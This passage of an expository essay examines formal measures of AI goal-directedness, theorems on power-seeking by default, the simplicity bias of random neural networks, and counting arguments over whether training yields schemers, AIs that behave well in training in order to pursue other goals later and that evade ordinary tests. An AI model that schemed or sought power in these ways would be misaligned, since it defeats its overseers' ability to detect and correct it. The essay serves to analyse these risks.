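*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar score, which takes the length of a behaviour and subtracts the length of the simplest goal for which it is optimal. Because every behaviour is optimal for a goal that values everything equally, the score adds to the goal's length the bits needed to pick out the behaviour from the others that are optimal for the same goal. A machine that maximises paperclips would score very high. A pocket calculator would score about zero, because stating its goal means stating the sums it does. The post places people in between. This score requires exact optimality, whereas Kosoy's compares a policy only with those that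 do at least as well, so Kosoy's can still give some credit to a mediocre chess player.

Beliefs need the same safeguard as goals, since a dogmatic prior can make an agent follow any computable policy. Kosoy first measured the bits in a prior ζ by its relative entropy to a universal prior ζ₀, written D(ζ₀‖ζ). Read in the usual way, this formula can count too few bits for a dogmatic prior. Suppose ζ puts weight 0.9 on the belief that any departure from π ends all reward, and spreads the other 0.1 in the same proportions as ζ₀. Every hypothesis then keeps at least a tenth of its original weight, so the relative entropy is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, however complicated π is. A long list of coin flips could then get a high score, since a rival would have to copy the flips to do as well.

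Kosoy's later version of the score, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), closes this gap. It appears in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. The prior now comes from a universal machine M, and she subtracts K(U, M), the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the machine together. Building a policy into the machine takes about as many bits as the policy itself, so dogmatic beliefs no longer have short descriptions. Counting the bits with a different machine still changes the score by at most a constant.

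### When computing time is free

Kosoy originally thought that counting description length alone would make the definition empty. The phrase "the best policy for goal U and prior ζ" is itself a description barely longer than U and ζ. If it counted as a program, no optimal policy could score above a small constant. She later realised that it doesn't count, because the universal prior is uncomputable, so no program can compute which policy is best. A policy that no program can match, such as AIXI, has an infinite score, and Kosoy calls it perfectly goal-directed.

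A computable policy can't score much more than its own length, since it matches its own performance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* loosely describes the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

By this standard, even a program that plays perfect chess scores low. The exhaustive-search program consists of the rules and a search routine, and the goal of winning must already include the rules. On this explanation, the program's score is at most about the length of the routine, perhaps a few hundred bits, because the score ignores how long the search takes.

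A reader of the 2023 post raised a general form of this objection. Optimisation methods tend to be short, and a program can approximate AIXI more and more closely by running longer. Adding a short formula for a huge number is enough to make it run for an enormous time. Such a program might pursue its goal extremely well and still score low. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said it is why she expects the version without computing limits to be only a toy model.

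Another reader suggested a program that tries every policy with up to n internal states and imitates the best one. The program would be so short that no policy with up to n states could score highly. Kosoy replied that the program couldn't tell which policy was best, because performance depends on the uncomputable prior. It could get closer to identifying the best policy with some digits of Chaitin's halting probability, but those digits would make it longer. She knows that an agent with n states scores at most on the order of n log n, but not whether any agents come close to that.

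Kosoy's more realistic version also counts computing time and memory. It treats an agent as a program that writes out a circuit, and the circuit chooses the agent's actions. The agent's complexity, C, combines five quantities: the program's length, the time and memory the circuit uses, and the time and memory the program uses to write the circuit. Kosoy compares the last two to the resources used in training. Each quantity has a weight, and she takes logarithms of the times so that searching through all strings of n bits, which takes about 2^n steps, adds about as much to C as storing n bits.

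Searching all of Shannon's roughly 10^43 chess positions takes at least 2^143 steps. A penalty of one bit for each doubling of time adds about 143 bits to the perfect player's complexity, and a higher penalty would add more. The player's score rises with its complexity, unless a less complex program plays equally well. How goal-directed an agent looks therefore depends on the penalty for computing time, which someone has to choose. Kosoy thinks, though, that raising the penalty can lower a score by at most a constant.

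### How rare high scores are

Kosoy's claims about rarity cover every computable sampler, meaning any program that uses random bits to pick a policy. Such a program could fill in a table of moves with coin flips, randomly set a neural network's weights, or simulate evolution.

One claim is that high scores become arbitrarily rare. For any sampler and any positive probability ε, there is a score g such that the sampler produces a policy scoring at least g with probability less than ε. Kosoy thought this could be proved but didn't give a proof.

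She also conjectured that a sampler's average score is at most a constant multiple of the sampler's complexity. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* restates this for description length alone, saying that the average score is at most about K(sampler). This was still a conjecture in 2023.

The claim about arbitrary rarity is weaker than it sounds. Any way of drawing whole numbers at random makes large enough numbers rare, whatever the numbers measure. If a sampler produces only computable policies, all their scores are finite, so the claim is automatically true. It is informative only for samplers that use an endless supply of random bits, such as a coin flip for every situation, because these can produce uncomputable policies. For these samplers, the claim means that policies with unlimited scores have measure zero. This is close to Manheim's "measure-zero subset", and has the advantage of covering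 every computable sampler at once.

The conjecture about averages is much more informative, because it indicates how high a score must be to be rare. If a sampler's average score is at most 1,000, then at most about one policy in 1,000 can score a million or more.

The bound is easy to prove for samplers that use no randomness. A 1,000-bit program can't output a policy that takes much more than 1,000 bits to describe, since the program is itself a description of the policy, and the score can't be much higher than that length. Random bits undermine this argument, because a short program that flips a million coins almost always outputs something that takes about a million bits to describe. Kosoy expects that these extra bits hardly ever help the agent pursue a simple goal.

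Kosoy also defines a variant of the score that uses how rare it is for a policy to do at least as well as π, instead of the length of the shortest policy that does. If a share p of policies, weighted by a universal prior, do at least as well, the variant counts log₂(1/p) bits. A policy in the top 1/1,024 therefore gets 10 bits, minus the bits for the goal and the machine.

We can derive a bound for this variant. If a goal and machine together take b bits, a policy must be in the top 2^-(k+b) of all policies under the universal prior to score k or more with them. Adding up these shares over all pairs gives at most 2^-k, because the weights 2^-b add up to at most 1. So at most 2^-k of policies score k or more with at least one pair. If the prior also covers samplers, one that takes s bits has a weight of about 2^-s, so it can produce high scores at most about 2^s times as often as the prior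 does. Its chance of producing a score of k or more is then at most about 2^(s−k). With a 100-bit sampler, at most about one policy in a million scores 120 or more. Kosoy leaves it open whether the variant always agrees with the original score to within a constant. If it does, her conjecture about description length is true.

### Samplers that contain intelligence

A sampler that always outputs the same clever policy is consistent with the conjecture. If the policy takes 500 bits and scores 400, the sampler also takes about 500 bits because it has to contain the policy, so its average score of 400 is within the bound.

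Evolution and training are harder cases, because a short program can run them for a very long time. Suppose a 5,000-bit program simulates a world in which creatures compete for billions of years, and outputs one of the survivors. If only description length counts, the conjecture limits the average score to about 5,000, however long the simulation runs. The survivors may still be brilliant, because the score leaves out whatever ability comes from computing time.

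When the complexity measure includes running time, each doubling of the run adds one bit to the sampler's complexity, so running the simulation a trillion trillion times longer adds only about 80 bits. Under the conjecture, the average score is at most a constant multiple of the sampler's total complexity.

Neither version implies that evolution or training rarely produces goal-directed agents. A 5,000-bit sampler would satisfy the conjecture even if every agent it produced scored 4,000. The description of a real training program also includes its data, and a terabyte of text can add as many as 8 trillion bits, which raises the bound so high that it excludes almost nothing. Kosoy's informal version of the conjecture is that intelligence is unlikely to arise by chance, but the formal version does not extend this to agents selected for their performance.

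### Low scores without irrationality

Even if the conjecture is true, a low score doesn't show that an agent is irrational. An agent that ranks ten items and always picks the higher-ranked of two passes Manheim's test perfectly. But its policy and its goal both have to specify the same ranking, which takes about 22 bits because there are 3.6 million possible rankings. Its policy is therefore hardly longer than its goal, and it scores about zero. An agent that tosses a coin for each pair of items also scores about zero, but it fails Manheim's test.

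The discussion under *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* includes a similar case, an agent that moves from state A to B, then to C, then back to A. A commenter and the post's author disagreed about whether any utility function could represent it. Kosoy's score is low either way, because the policy is too short to score highly under any goal.

Simple agents therefore score low, whether or not they are consistent, and so do complicated agents whose behaviour serves no simple goal. Only the second group resembles the bad chess players in Manheim's post. Kosoy's conjecture implies Manheim's thesis only if we define rationality as a high score, which would make a thermostat irrational.

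Kosoy conjectured that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs, but later came to think her formal statement of this was false. Her 2023 post proposed another version, in which two goals with the same perfect policy would have to be nearly equivalent. A reader asked whether one could change a goal only in situations the policy never reaches. Kosoy agreed that this refuted the conjecture. If a perfect policy never takes some action, we can set the value of everything that follows that action to zero, and the policy will still be the best. She thinks a weaker version might be true.

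### Most goals

Other researchers have asked whether agents with most goals would seek power, and have tried to answer without choosing a measure over goals. They assume that every agent pursues its goal rationally, so their results don't show how common irrational agents are. But these researchers face the same problem of defining "most."

In 2021, Alexander Turner and co-authors addressed this problem by counting permutations, or ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. They count a statement as true of most reward functions if, for any starting assignment of rewards, at least as many permutations make it true as make it false.

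Suppose an agent at a fork must choose a room and stay there permanently. The left path leads to one room and the right path leads to two. We can assign three different rewards to the three rooms in six ways, and in four of them the best room is on the right. The count is the same whether the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 1,000, so we don't need to know how likely any particular set of three rewards is. But we have to weight all six assignments equally, which excludes any process that tends to create agents that prefer the room on the left.

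*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a similar idea in a more general setting. Instead of agents that move through a Markov decision process and add up discounted rewards, as in Turner and co-authors' work, it considers any finite tree of choices and chance events, and any goal that assigns each final outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The agents maximise expected utility, and their goals come from an unknown probability distribution that must meet three conditions.

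The distribution must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged. It therefore can't favour particular outcomes. If the outcomes are getting an apple or a million dollars, agents must be as likely to prefer the apple as the money, as in Manheim's count. This requirement also excludes most of what developers try to do when they train an AI system to want something in particular.

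The distribution must also be regular, meaning that every region of possible goals with some volume has positive probability. This rules out a distribution in which every goal gives each outcome either 0 or 1, but allows one as close to this as we like. Finally, the distribution must be almost surely non-uniform, so that agents indifferent between all outcomes have probability zero. Tarsney thinks such agents hardly count as agents anyway.

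Within this class, some predictions hold under every distribution. Suppose an agent can either commit to outcome A now or keep both A and B available. If ties between A and B have probability zero, half of the agents prefer B and keep both available. The other half prefer A, which they can get either way, so they toss a coin. In total, 75% keep both available. Tarsney proves more generally that if one option lets an agent bring about every lottery (probability distribution over outcomes) that another does, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

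Critics such as Gallow object that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. Tarsney accepts that these results are mathematically elementary, but points out that they also show agents will make some sacrifice or run some risk for more power. The greater limitation is that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so one option rarely includes everything the other offers.

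Having more options is not enough once the options differ. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the names of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two that going down offers, so going down seems to give more power. But compared with going up, both of those lotteries only move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. An agent therefore goes down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which is true half the time.

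Some choices have no answer that holds under every measure in the class. Suppose there are ten outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it choose one outcome to have a probability of 3/12, while the other nine have 1/12 each.

An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one is certain of a good result if it rules out the bad one, but has only an 11/12 chance if it picks a favourite. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/9 chance if it rules out one of the others and a 1/4 chance if it picks its favourite. A distribution can satisfy all three conditions and still consist almost entirely of either type, so the share of agents that choose to rule out an outcome can be close to 100% or close to zero. Therefore, no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and also predict, under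 every distribution in the class, which one agents are more likely to choose.

Tarsney thinks the results are more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome would help achieve almost any goal. The results may predict little where no agent can hope for that much power and seeking power requires substantial sacrifices.

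*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* suggests defining an agent's intelligence by how far it tends to achieve things that are useful for almost any goal, such as harnessing energy, so that a paperclip maximiser doesn't count as stupid for making no staples. But if no complete ranking of power exists, agents that gain different kinds of power sometimes can't be ranked by intelligence unless we assume more about which goals are common.

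The post also notes that a neutral measure over goals depends on how we describe the world, and cites Bertrand's paradox. Goals spread evenly over the states of quantum physics might look like very specific preferences to an observer who thinks in terms of Newtonian physics. Counting permutations has the same problem. Suppose the room on the left of the fork has three chairs, and we describe the same building by counting each chair as a separate outcome but each room on the right as one. Three of the five outcomes are now on the left, so 60% of the ways of assigning five different rewards favour going left, compared with a third when we counted rooms. Both counts treat all their outcomes symmetrically.

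## Random neural networks and the dispute over counting arguments

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually set the weights at random and then train the network, gradually changing them so that its outputs score better on examples. Neural networks therefore involve an actual random draw, unlike tables of choices. But drawing a network's weights at random is very different from drawing its behaviour at random, and a long dispute about the goals of future AI systems depends partly on that difference.

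### A network with two inputs

The difference appears even in a single threshold unit with two inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a number b (the bias), and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if not. There are four possible pairs of inputs and two possible outputs for each pair, so there are 16 possible functions. If we draw functions uniformly, each has a probability of 6.25%.

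Suppose we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero. The unit always outputs +1 if b is greater than |w₁| + |w₂|, because the inputs then can't bring the total below zero. It copies its first input if w₁ is greater than |w₂| + |b|. The conditions for always outputting −1, copying the second input, and reversing either input have the same form, so all six behaviours are equally likely. Each condition picks out a four-sided cone that fills arccos(−1/3)/π − 1/2, or about 10.8%, of the space of possible values.

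If none of the three numbers outweighs the other two, the unit computes an AND-type or OR-type function, which gives one output for a single pair of inputs and the opposite output for the other three. There are eight such functions, and they make up the remaining 35%, or about 4.4% each.

No weights produce the last two functions, which are exclusive-or (true when the inputs differ) and its negation. The totals for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2b, and so do the totals for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so the totals in one pair can't both be positive while those in the other are both zero or negative.

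| Function | How many | Each, if we draw functions uniformly | Each, if we draw weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, or copies or reverses one input | 6 | 6.25% | 10.8% |
| AND and OR types | 8 | 6.25% | 4.4% |
| Exclusive-or types | 2 | 6.25% | 0 |

The probability of each function also depends on how we draw the weights and bias and how we label the inputs. If b is always zero, the four functions that copy or reverse one input have a probability of 25% each, and no others occur. If b comes from a much wider distribution than the weights do, nearly every unit is constant. If we label the inputs 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, each constant function has a probability of 27.7%, although we draw the weights and the bias exactly as before.

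The share of agents with consistent preferences also depends on how the agents are generated. In Manheim's count, 75% of agents have no cycle among three items, and about 1 in 10 million have none among ten. Suppose instead that a network scores each item separately and the agent prefers the higher-scoring item. Barring ties, this gives the agent an ordering for any weights and any number of items, so every such agent passes Manheim's test.

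Other designs fall in between. Suppose an agent is a single unit that takes two items as input, in alphabetical order. It has one weight for each item in first place and another for each item in second place, and it prefers the first item if the two items' weights add up to more than zero. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then the sums for A–B and B–C are positive and the sum for A–C is not. But the A–C sum shares a weight with each of the other sums, so it tends to have the same sign. The probability of this cycle is therefore 1/24, compared with 1/8 for coin tosses. The reverse cycle is equally likely, so about 92% of these agents have no cycle.

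### A bias towards simple functions

Researchers have made the same comparison for larger networks, mainly to explain why trained networks do well on examples they have not seen. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up.

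Some functions appeared repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely fitted a rule in which the most common function has a probability of about 1.1% and the nth most common has 1/n of that probability. If the rule holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities vary by about 39 orders of magnitude, though no sample could confirm this for the rarest ones. The common functions were simple, meaning that their lists of 128 outputs contain many repeats and are easy to compress. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

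Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory. When many inputs to a simple process lead to the same output, a random input produces a given output with probability at most 2^(−aK + b), where K is the output's approximate complexity, and a and b depend only on the process. The bound implies that any function a network strongly favours is simple, but it doesn't prove that a network favours some functions over others.

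A simple function can be far more likely than a complex one and still belong to a small minority, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues examined how the higher probability of each simple function combines with the greater number of complex ones. They used a ten-layer network for the same 2^128 functions, with units whose bias towards simplicity weakens as the spread of the initial weights grows.

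With a narrow spread, the effects nearly cancelled, and the network was about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Most random networks computed complex functions when the spread was eight times as wide, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. A typical network's behavior therefore depended on a single setting, but that setting hardly mattered for the more common type of unit that Valle Pérez and colleagues had used.

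Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a function drawn uniformly from these does no better than chance on the test. When the target function was simple, the narrow-spread network did well and the wide-spread one did markedly worse. Both did badly on very complex targets. A bias towards simplicity helps only because the patterns people train networks on tend to be simple.

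A bias towards simplicity is also different from a bias towards rationality. Like the universal prior, it favours simple bad policies, such as making the same choice in every situation, as well as simple good ones.

Some recent work questions how much "simple" means here. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every method of prediction favours simplicity under some way of describing hypotheses, and says there is little use in treating the random-network prior as a proxy for the universal prior. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects networks to short programs differently, through the common practice of keeping weights small during training. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical learning theory proves that choosing from a simple class of models leads to good predictions on new data, but nobody has an equivalent proof for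 preferring simple individual models.

### Random networks that fit the data

The volume hypothesis is one account of how random networks relate to trained ones. On this account, most of the volume of weight settings that fit the training data consists of settings that also do well on new data, and training tends to find them for that reason. A trained network would then resemble a random network that happens to fit the training data.

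The early evidence was favourable. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data and counted how often each function appeared. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Mingard and colleagues cite this work as showing that, to a first approximation, SGD finds each function as often as random sampling among networks that fit the data.

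Later experiments gave conflicting results. Random networks did worse than trained ones in tests with at most 32 training examples, but about equally well in tests with much more data. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so the space was finite and they could estimate how many networks reached each level of accuracy. They did this with a random walk that steers away from accuracy levels it has already visited often. The amount of steering a level requires shows how common networks at that level are.

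In one test, they used 30 images of handwritten digits. A typical random network that fit all 30 identified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% for a network trained by plain gradient descent and 10% for guessing. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% for the random network and 88.5% for the trained one, so the gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to 13.5. They made twelve such comparisons, using three network designs, two sets of images and two training methods. In all twelve, the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30, although in four it grew slightly between 300 and 600.

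Random networks that fit enough data are a rough guide to trained ones, but trained networks perform better. Pakman and colleagues caution that their small networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones.

Networks that fit are themselves extremely rare. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. Starting from the trained weights, they moved in random directions until the model's predictions changed by more than a small amount. From these distances, they estimated that the surrounding region contains about 1 part in 10^360,000,000 of the initial distribution. The true chance of drawing an equivalent network is probably higher, because the method tends to underestimate and the figure leaves out networks elsewhere that behave the same way.

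The region shrank as training went on. Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which they had trained to fit the training data but do badly on other images. The poisoned network was in the smaller region. This suggests that competent networks can be common among those that fit the data even if they are extremely rare among all random networks.

### Small targets in many dimensions

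The figure for Pythia has about 12 zeros for each of the model's weights, so much of its size comes from the number of weights. The same effect explains a recent estimate of how rare agency is. In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) describes an ideal agent's objective as a mixture of curiosity (seeking out what one predicts badly) and empowerment (keeping many options open whose results one can predict). Kapelko then estimates what share of all reward functions come close to this ideal.

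Suppose a reward function gives each of n points a value between 0 and M, and counts as agentic if its value is within ε of the ideal at every point. At each point, the qualifying values span an interval of length 2ε, so the share of functions that are agentic is (2ε/M)^n. If M is 1, ε is 0.05 and there are 100 points, the share is 1 in 10^100.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the ideal is. The share stays the same if we replace the ideal with an objective that rewards laziness, or with 100 arbitrary numbers, as long as the target isn't too close to 0 or M at any point. If we divided the whole space into boxes of this size, every function we drew would land in a box that had only a 1 in 10^100 chance of containing it. Kapelko accepts this and attributes the result more to the properties of the function space, since it is hard to fill any volume in high dimensions. Kapelko also warns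 that the calculation ignores the agent's environment.

The choice of ε is another weakness. Kapelko sets it at 10^-360, an estimate of the best precision with which a network of ten billion weights and 20 layers could approximate a function. But that precision has no bearing on how close to the ideal something must be to count as an agent. Using 0.05 instead multiplies the share by more than 10^358 for every point.

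A single box also represents the set of agents poorly, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but can move a reward function out of the box. Kapelko later proposes a metric that removes such differences by standardising rewards before comparing them, but calculates the share without standardising.

Despite the tiny share, Kapelko thinks agency is likely to emerge in large models because the ideal objective is smooth and convex, and so easy for training to reach. This argument is questionable, since many objectives unrelated to agency are also smooth.

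### Counting arguments about goals

The choice of measure has been most contentious in the debate over whether training will produce schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training only because this helps them pursue some other goal later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith sets out what he calls the counting argument for expecting schemers. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during training. An AI that collects them for their own sake, or for the sake of the reward, needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it collects the coins only to get through training with that goal intact. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

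Carlsmith doubts this strict version because it assumes that training is equally likely to select each model. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a diner may still go to the Mexican one because he prefers the food. Carlsmith also notes that people can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. He imagines that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome these odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

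He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways of being a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He calls this version unprincipled and informal, and acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals seems infinite and needs a measure instead of a count.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope respond with a parody of the counting argument. There are "more" networks that merely memorise their training data than networks that do well on new data, because memorisers can do almost anything on other inputs, while networks that do well on them must compute fairly specific functions. By the reasoning of the counting argument, training should therefore produce memorisers, but it usually doesn't.

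Belrose and Pope's example is a network trained on 992 problems to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. They report that the share of these functions that get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Using logarithms, we can estimate it at about 1 in 10^185,000,000, but the network still learned to add.

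Belrose and Pope think the counting argument goes wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, which leads to Bertrand's paradox. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion that the principle may be applied only to the variables that explain the others. That might permit counting goals but not behaviours, if an AI had a separate "goal slot" that determined what it did. But they think an AI's goal is only a way of summarising its behaviour, so they see no slot to fill at random. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

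In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that a sound counting argument counts ways of implementing a function, not functions. Suppose the data lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while countless others fit the data and then depart from the line. But a program for the line can be short, which leaves room for comments and other code that does nothing, so a great many programs compute it.

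The experiments on random networks support Hubinger here. A network that fits its training data should be useless on new data if we draw functions uniformly, but should do fairly well if we draw weights instead. The parody therefore refutes the uniform measure over functions but not every counting argument. However, Hubinger's reply doesn't establish that schemers are common in the space of weights, and nobody has measured how common they are.

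Another commenter reviewed the essay more than a year later and defended a broader claim. The commenter accepted that one always needs some measure, but argued that under every measure that seems reasonable, an AI ends up caring about something other than human values, so most goals are misaligned. A critic replied that counting then adds nothing to the argument. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a biased coin, almost all possible guesses about the bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that it is close to 0.6.

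The critic also thought the argument would rule out image classifiers and language assistants, which work because networks often generalize from their training as people intended. In one experiment, an AI trained on a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of every level learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training rounds fixed this, though countless strange policies would have fitted those rounds too.

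A third participant pointed out that a capable schemer, waiting for an opportunity to act differently, would also give the right answers in training, whatever its goal. Ordinary tests therefore can't distinguish it from an honest system. This seems right, and it limits what the parody shows, because the test used the same kind of addition problems as training.

In May 2026, a post on the same forum revived the dispute. Its author argued that counting goals projects complicated systems onto a simpler space, which can distort proportions much as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. A commenter replied that friendly minds occupy a large share of almost none of the many spaces one could choose, which the author called a counting argument about counting arguments.

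The commenter then proposed a definite measure. It covers every possible setting of an enormous language model's weights, at a fixed numerical precision, that produces a superintelligence. The commenter thought the friendly share of these settings would surely be tiny unless one built very specific information into the measure. The author found this more reasonable but compared it to biology. Perhaps only a minute fraction of the possible DNA sequences that produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

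By the end, the author agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, and the commenter agreed that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the odds. Neither specified which measures are reasonable, so the claim that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable measure is a conjecture. Tarsney's theorems, by contrast, state the conditions a measure must meet.

### From misaligned goals to irrational agents

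Manheim's claim does not hold under every reasonable measure. If irrationality means having cyclic preferences, then every agent whose network scores items separately is rational, even with random weights, and scoring items separately is an ordinary design. The claim probably holds for random weights if irrationality means playing chess badly, since nothing about a random network makes it likely to play well.

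The objection about selection applies even more strongly to Manheim's claim than to Carlsmith's argument about schemers. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance, which overlooks that evolution doesn't work by chance alone. Carlsmith at least accounts for training's selection for high reward by comparing only models that score well. A chess network that blunders scores badly, so training changes it directly.

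The result of Carlsmith's halving calculation depends heavily on the space. Manheim's chance of 1 in 10^59 for a perfect game corresponds to about 196 halvings, which a large training run could easily supply. But a complete table of moves for all of Shannon's 10^43 positions would need about 5 × 10^43 halvings, far more than any training run could supply. Training still produces strong players because a network uses the same weights to choose moves in many positions, rather than storing a separate move for each, so a change that improves one choice tends to improve others.

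Selection does less to rule out inconsistencies that don't affect performance in training. Suppose training teaches an agent to prefer A to B and B to C, but never tests it on A and C. If the agent decides the untested pair by tossing a coin, its preferences form a cycle half the time. If it is the unit that reads both items at once, and we draw its weights at random from those that give the two trained answers, the chance of a cycle is 1/6. If it scores each item separately, the chance is zero. All three agents perform equally well in training, so we can't use their performance to tell which is consistent. We can't tell by counting the possible answers to the untested question either.

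## People and language models compared with random choosers

People and language models exist, so we can test how consistent their choices are. But a good score may mean little, because some tests are so easy that random choices usually pass. Economists therefore compare people with random agents, which serve as a benchmark and not as a prediction of how anyone behaves.

### Choices from budgets

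The method is called revealed preference because it infers what people prefer from what they buy instead of asking them. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. She contradicts herself if she later buys the second bundle at prices that make the first one cheaper. A longer chain of purchases can also be contradictory, much like a cycle of preferences.

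The standard test is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Under this axiom, if a chain of purchases reveals that bundle A is at least as good as bundle B, the shopper must never buy B when A would cost less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson, who proposed an axiom for pairs of choices in 1938, and Hendrik Houthakker, who extended it to chains in 1950. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains it.

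GARP is therefore a version of the any-goal standard that excludes some goals. The shopper must prefer more to less, because any purchases would pass if she could be indifferent to everything. Her goal must also depend only on the goods and stay the same from one purchase to the next. The goal doesn't have to be sensible, so someone who always spends her whole income on left shoes passes.

Suppose a shopper spends $2 each day on two goods, x and y. On the first day, x costs $1 and y costs $2, so she can buy any bundle on the line x + 2y = 2. On the second day the prices swap, and the line becomes 2x + y = 2. The lines cross at 2/3 of a unit of each good.

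If she buys less than 2/3 of a unit of x on the first day, that bundle would cost less than $2 on the second day. If she buys less than 2/3 of a unit of y on the second day, that bundle would have cost less than $2 on the first. She contradicts herself if she does both, which means spending more than two thirds of her money on the more expensive good each day.

How often she contradicts herself depends on how she chooses. If she picks a point uniformly along each line, she has a 1/3 chance each day of spending more than two thirds of her money on the more expensive good, so she contradicts herself with probability 1/9. If she always splits her spending evenly, she never contradicts herself. If she tosses a coin each day and spends everything on one good, the probability is 1/4.

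On average, all three kinds of shopper buy one unit of x on the first day and half a unit on the second, when x costs twice as much. The economist Gary Becker made the general point in "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962). Shoppers who choose at random from what they can afford still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises, because they can no longer afford bundles with a lot of it. A market can therefore respond to prices as economists expect even if nobody in it chooses consistently.

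### How demanding a test is

In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars measured how demanding a consistency test is by asking how often Becker's random shoppers would fail it on the same budgets that the real subjects faced. In the example, eight out of nine uniform shoppers pass, so a person's passing is hardly impressive.

The test is harder to pass with more budgets. Suppose each of the two lines comes up n times. A uniform shopper fails if, at least once on each line, she spends more than two thirds of her money on the more expensive good. The probability of this is (1 − (2/3)^n)², which is 11% for two budgets (n = 1) and 97% for twenty (n = 10).

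Since almost everyone fails a long enough test, economists also measure how badly people fail. The most common score is Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). A purchase counts as revealing a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most a given fraction of the money spent. The score is the largest fraction at which no contradictions remain. A shopper who spends all her money each day on whichever good is more expensive gets 0.5, because each day's bundle would have cost half as much on the other day. A shopper with no contradictions gets 1.

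| Budgets | Uniform along the line: share that fail | Uniform along the line: average CCEI | Everything on one good: share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.98 | 25% |
| 4 | 31% | 0.94 | 56% |
| 6 | 50% | 0.90 | 77% |
| 10 | 75% | 0.82 | 94% |
| 20 | 97% | 0.70 | 99.8% |

Shoppers who choose at random average 0.98 on two budgets, so an average that high is not impressive by itself. The arrangement of the budgets matters as well as their number. If one budget line lies entirely inside another, no pair of choices from them can conflict, so everyone would pass a test made up of such lines. The benchmark also depends on what "random" means. Random shoppers who spend everything on one good fail more often than those who choose uniformly, while those who vary slightly around an even split would rarely fail.

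### How people do

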